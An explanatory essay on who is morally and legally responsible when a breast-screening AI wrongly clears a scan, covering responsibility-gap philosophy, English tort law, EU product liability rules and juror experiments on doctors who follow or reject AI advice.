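*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises an argument that the philosopher Andreas Matthias made in 2004. When a machine fails, people normally trace the failure to its designers, or to whoever owned or controlled it, because those people decided how it would operate. This is harder with a machine that learns, because nobody programmed the behaviour that caused the harm. Matthias concluded that society must either give up the benefits of learning machines or accept that nobody can be held responsible for some of what they do.

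A responsibility gap exists when nobody is to blame for a harm, which is different from not knowing how to divide the blame among several people. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates the difference with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had left the doors open, another had not checked them, and the designers had made mistakes too. Several people were therefore responsible, and the difficulty was to work out each one's share.

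The missed cancer looks more like the ferry case. People chose the scans that trained the software, set the score below which no radiologist would look, and approved the arrangement after a trial on past scans. They could predict roughly how many scans with cancer the software would clear, though not that this woman's would be one of them. Matthias's argument is stronger for a machine that keeps learning after its owner has tested it, because its error rate may no longer match the one measured in the test.

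### Users who cannot check the system

Jeroen van den Hoven argued that some users are not responsible for relying on a computer system when it is wrong. *How to be a responsible slave* (Rooksby, 2009) sets out his argument and disputes it. Van den Hoven had in mind people such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who have good reason to trust an expert system but cannot assess its output. Nobody can follow everything the system is doing, it may contain hidden errors, and they must decide before they can get outside advice. He called such users "epistemically enslaved". Since they do not know the grounds for what they accept as true, they cannot fully decide for themselves what to do or justify it to others. Van den Hoven thought this deprived them of the autonomy that moral responsibility requires.

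Rooksby replies that this kind of dependence is very common. People rely on mechanics and builders whose work they cannot assess, often under time pressure, and if that removed responsibility, they would be responsible for far less than anyone supposes. Rooksby also denies that the system compels its users to believe it. An air traffic controller might see a plane heading for a runway that the system reports as clear. The controller might believe her own eyes but still act on the report, because the system is usually more reliable than she is. If there is a crash, she can argue that deferring was rational, but she cannot claim that she had no choice.

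Users may also have a choice about what to do with the information. In one of van den Hoven's cases, French police shot and killed a driver because a computer had wrongly listed the car as stolen. Rooksby points out that even if the officers could not have known about the error, the computer record contained no instruction to shoot. This argument applies less well to the breast-screening clinic's staff, who had no decision left to make once the software marked a scan as clear. The clinic had already chosen what would happen to those scans.

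Van den Hoven preserved some responsibility by arguing that people with a task must also make sure that conditions allow them to do it without causing harm. Rooksby thinks this is too much to expect of individual employees. A user with no technical training cannot find programming errors that even the designers missed, and a junior employee cannot make managers supply accurate information. She would first give the duty to the organisation, which could then assign the checks to particular people and give them enough time and training. On this view, a radiologist who had no part in choosing the software should not be blamed for its design, but the clinic cannot excuse itself by showing that no single employee could have detected the fault.

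### Answering for the decision to delegate

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, traces responsibility back to the people who decided to delegate. In one of her examples, a care home uses robots that help residents stand and that adapt to each person's preferences. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and for no discernible reason the robot pulls too hard and injures his shoulders and wrists. Although nobody foresaw the harm, Porter argues that it is attributable both to the people who used the robot and to those who designed and approved it for that purpose. They also deserve blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the robot did not morally justify the risk.

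By this reasoning, the clinic must answer for the missed cancer even though nobody there knew about it. It can explain why it chose the software even if nobody can explain the particular output, as in Millar and Kerr's paradox. It would also have to say what it hoped to gain by delegating, since catching more cancers would justify more risk than saving radiologists' time.

An explanation of the policy may not be enough for the woman. Danaher describes a European Commission report that distinguishes three things a victim might lack: someone to give a public account of the harm, someone to blame and someone to pay. The clinic can give an account. If it chose and monitored the software carefully, there may be nobody to blame, but the same is true when a careful radiologist misses a tumour, and it was true in *Roe*, where contaminated anaesthetic paralysed the patients.

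Delegation can change who gets compensated. Suppose the clinic's radiologists would miss twelve cancers a year, three of them through carelessness, while the system would miss eight. Three of the women whose cancers the radiologists missed could win damages for negligence. If the clinic chose the system carefully, perhaps none of the eight women could, because no one was careless. Four fewer women would have a cancer missed, but those who were harmed would lose the chance to show that a reader was careless with their scan.

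The clinic could make up for this by accepting responsibility in advance. It might promise every patient that it will pay if the software misses a tumour that a competent radiologist would have found, and insure itself against the cost. The clinic could then pay without pretending that an employee had done wrong, and a patient harmed by a policy that worked well for others would receive compensation, not just an apology.

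Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something morally important, such as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. People may persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, make it and live with the guilt, or pass it to someone else, who then bears the guilt. Danaher argues that passing the choice to a machine can do less harm, because the machine does not suffer. But he thinks people benefit only if they accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

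Letting a machine decide might be a kindness to a doctor who would otherwise have to choose between dying patients. But the machine needs a rule for choosing, and the family of a patient who was not chosen can still ask who approved that rule. Danaher claims this benefit only for some cases, and the missed cancer is not one of them, because reading a mammogram does not require a radiologist to sacrifice one patient for another.

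### One missed cancer in court

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the final version of its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, in July 2026. The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. Few such cases have reached the courts, so lawyers are using it to predict how claims like the woman's would go.

She could first consider suing a doctor but, since no radiologist read her scan, only one who had helped to set up the arrangement. If a radiologist had read it and agreed with the software, she would have to show that relying on the software failed the *Bolam* and *Bolitho* tests. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that a doctor who did not understand the tool or failed to oversee its output would be at risk. But if relying on the tool was reasonable and its output was wrong,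 the doctor would argue that there was no breach, and the claim would fail.

The woman would have a better chance against the clinic. It is liable for its employees' carelessness, but not in the same way for software, which cannot be negligent in law. She could also argue that the clinic itself was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the system. The clinic might cite *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket club was not liable to a woman hit by a ball from its ground because the risk was so small. Berz suggests a court could similarly decide that a hospital need not give up a very beneficial system because of a small risk, as long as it has taken reasonable precautions.

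The clinic's non-delegable duty might help the woman even if the clinic had been careful. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool and cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even after taking all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. It would then have to recover the money from the developer. But the woman might still have to prove that the tool was faulty. If the clinic's trial had predicted eight missed cancers a year and the software missed eight, it may have been working as expected.

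Third, she could sue the developer. Mandagere reports that a developer may owe patients a duty if it should have known that its software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the taskforce thinks developers are more likely to be liable the more a system does without human input. But if the developer sold the software as an aid to radiologists, it could reply that the clinic chose to use it without a radiologist.

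The woman would also have to prove that the developer was careless, for example that it tested the software on too few women like her. Her claim may fail if a reasonable programmer could not have predicted this kind of failure. The developer might also argue that the software's learning broke the causal link between the developer's work and the missed cancer. APIL, an association of lawyers for injured people, warned in its response to the draft statement that this could leave a "justice gap". The taskforce compares an autonomous system to a child, whose actions usually do not break the causal link.

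Whoever she sues, she has to show that the carelessness or fault probably made her worse off. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that his cancerous lump was harmless. The delay reduced his chance of surviving for ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. A woman whose cancer was probably already incurable at the time of the scan could lose for the same reason.

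The taskforce suggests that courts might relax the rules on causation if nobody can establish what an opaque system would otherwise have done. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), an asbestos case, it was enough that the employers' breaches had materially increased the risk of disease. Courts may not need to relax the rules here, because an expert can mix the woman's scan with others, give them to several radiologists, and run the software on hers again. This is possible only if the clinic kept the scan and the developer kept the version of the software that read it.

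### When the records are missing

English courts can draw inferences against defendants who should have kept evidence and did not. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, which made it harder for an employee to prove his case. The Court of Appeal held that judges should view the employee's evidence generously and the employer's critically. The same principle appears in *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), where a goldsmith had kept the stones from a jewel that a boy had found, and the jury had to presume that they were of the finest quality unless he produced them.

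A missing record does not always count against the defendant. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the claimant asked the court to draw a conclusion from a missing telephone log. The judge refused because the defendant had no duty to preserve the log. Courts consider whether there was such a duty and how closely the missing record relates to the alleged breach. The claimant still has to prove the case, but may be able to do so with less evidence.

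Berz thinks that courts could treat medical AI in the same way. If a clinic deleted a system's outputs or never recorded how staff responded to them, a court might infer that the records would have helped the patient. Berz adds that a user of a black box "may not be permitted to hide inside it". The argument is convincing for what the clinic could have recorded, such as the woman's score, the threshold and the software version, but less so for the network's reasoning. The employer in *Keefe* could have measured the noise, whereas a clinic may be unable to get an intelligible explanation of why a neural network gave a scan a low score. If using such a system was reasonable, its opacity is not a breach of duty, and the clinic has not withheld anything.

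Screening services should also keep their records for much longer than the minimum in the European Union's AI Act. Berz cites the Act's requirement that organisations using high-risk systems keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. A woman who receives a false all-clear may not learn of her cancer for two years, and by then a clinic could have complied with that rule and still deleted the evidence she needed.

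In the interviews described in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), one physician worried that documenting whether they had accepted or rejected AI advice could affect their liability. But under *Keefe*, a gap in the notes can also help the patient's case, so doctors still have a reason to keep the record.

### Defective products and proposals for reform

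A patient who cannot prove that anyone was careless may be able to claim for a defective product. The European Union's new product liability directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

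A product is defective under the directive if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a mistake alone does not prove a defect. If a developer states that its software finds 90% of cancers, and it does, a woman whose cancer it missed cannot prove a defect by pointing to that miss alone. She would have a better case if the software found only 60% of cancers in women with dense breasts and the developer had not said so.

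English law is less favourable to patients. Clyde & Co explain that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably covers an X-ray machine with built-in AI, but may not cover software supplied on its own. A patient's rights could therefore depend on whether the clinic bought the program as part of a machine or as a download. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, plans to consult on changing this.

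The directive makes it easier to sue manufacturers, but does little about clinics that use sound software badly. The European Union also planned an AI Liability Directive to help claimants prove fault, but withdrew it. Some academics would go further and drop the fault requirement. Berz cites a 2021 article by Marchisio in support of no-fault rules for AI, and work by Wendehorst that considers making a system's operator liable. New Zealand already compensates many people injured by medical treatment, whether or not anyone was at fault.

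How such a rule would affect patients depends on whether it also covers human errors. The clinic's radiologists miss twelve cancers a year in the earlier example, three of them carelessly, and its system misses eight. The clinic would have to pay for these numbers of missed cancers:

| Rule | If radiologists read the scans | If the system reads the scans |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only for carelessness | 3 | 0 |
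| Liability for every software error, but only careless human ones | 3 | 8 |
| Liability for every missed cancer | 12 | 8 |

If the clinic were strictly liable only for software errors, switching to the automated system would make it pay for more errors, even though the system is safer, whereas if it were liable for every missed cancer, it would pay for fewer. The present rule also gives the clinic a reason to switch, but it would do so even if the system missed 20 cancers, as long as a court accepted that the clinic had been careful. Liability for every missed cancer therefore gives the clinic the best incentive, because its costs would rise and fall with the number of women harmed. That rule would also be the most expensive, and someone would have to decide which cancers were visible enough to count as missed.

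Other proposals concern how to divide liability between defendants. Under proportionate liability, each pays only for its own share of the fault. If a clinic is 30% at fault for a £100,000 loss and a bankrupt developer is 70% at fault, the patient gets £30,000. Under joint and several liability, she can recover the full amount from the clinic, which must then try to recover the developer's share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. The paper mentions a 2026 Colorado law that instead divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases.

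Their proposal rests on an experiment with 199 Americans who acted as jurors. The cases were not medical, and included a faked kidnapping and a loss of data. When participants could assign fault to the AI itself, 36% did so. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers counted, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. A victim's share of the fault usually reduces their compensation and in some states can eliminate it. Jurors would have little reason to blame a screening patient, but they might blame a patient who had followed a chatbot's advice.

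### How people judge doctors who follow or reject AI

In the United States, juries usually decide whether a doctor was negligent. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) was the first study to test how potential jurors would judge a doctor who had used AI. In the study's scenario, an AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as large for a woman with ovarian cancer. The doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,356 American adults.

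Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. The average ratings were as follows, with higher numbers meaning a more reasonable decision:

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
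| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

Participants were hardest on the doctor who gave an unusual dose against the AI's advice, though in the United States the penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, participants did not favour the doctor who refused it. Americans in 2020 rated the one who refused slightly lower than the one who accepted, and in 2023 the difference was not significant in either country. This conflicts with Price, Gerke and Cohen's prediction that standard care would be the safer choice whatever the AI advised.

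Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The physicians' average rating for accepting the advice was about 6, whether the advice was standard or unusual. Their average was 5.79 for rejecting unusual advice and 5.31 for rejecting standard advice. Their answers may be a better guide to English cases than the American ones, since English judges decide these claims without juries and hear from medical experts. But the physicians worked in university hospitals and read a single short scenario about one drug, with no lawyers or witnesses to question it.

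A larger effect appeared when the AI was right and the doctor was wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which more than 1,300 American adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to versions with no AI, with an AI that also missed the problem, or with an AI that found it. Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

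For the brain bleed, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a post by AZmed, which sells radiology software, reports that the figure was 50.0% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 72.9% when the AI had found it. For the cancer, it gives figures of 63.5% and 78.7%. The 72.9% fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false.

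The same group published a further study, with 282 participants, in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would also protect the radiologist when the AI missed the abnormality.

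### Whether these judgments reward the best choice

A radiologist who knew these results would be reluctant to dismiss an AI's warning. That would help patients if the radiologist's dismissals were usually wrong, but it could also discourage good ones. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 100 flags and is right about 95 of them. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the five mistakes do as much harm as 50 false alarms. Calling back all 100 women would have caused 95 false alarms, so the dismissals are better for patients. But the safest course for the radiologist is to call everyone back, because the five women with cancer can sue, and about three-quarters of jurors might side with them, while the 95 healthy women will never know that the radiologist spared them a frightening recall.

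*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) mathematically models how doctors who take liability into account use AI. Under the conditions it analyses, doctors may avoid using the AI for some patients, but they always follow it when they do use it, so a hospital that relied on them to catch the AI's mistakes would catch none.

Jurors' reactions to unusual treatment advice are less worrying. If they judge doctors about equally for accepting or rejecting it, a doctor can choose whichever seems better for the patient. Their harshness towards doctors who reject standard advice also makes some sense, because those doctors have gone against both normal practice and the system's advice. That harshness would be unfair only to a doctor with good evidence that the patient was an exception, and that doctor could present the evidence at trial.

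Jurors seem to judge a radiologist's decision to dismiss a flag more sensibly when they are told how often the system is wrong. In Berz's screening example, about 91% of flags are false. Jurors who knew this would understand why a radiologist had not treated a flag as proof. Hospitals should already measure their systems' errors for their patients' sake, and this gives them a legal reason to do so as well. But an error rate can also excuse too much, because it does not show whether the radiologist looked carefully at the scan in question.

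In each of these experiments on doctors, a doctor made the final decision, so none of them shows how jurors would judge a clinic that let software clear scans by itself. If jurors were harsher on that clinic, it might pay a radiologist to approve every scan at a glance, mainly to have someone to blame. Nguyen and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's term for a person in this position, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The clinic could avoid this by accepting liability for decisions made under a policy that it has tested and audits regularly. Its radiologists would then have less reason to call back healthy women to protect themselves, and a woman with a missed cancer could claim against an organisation that can pay.
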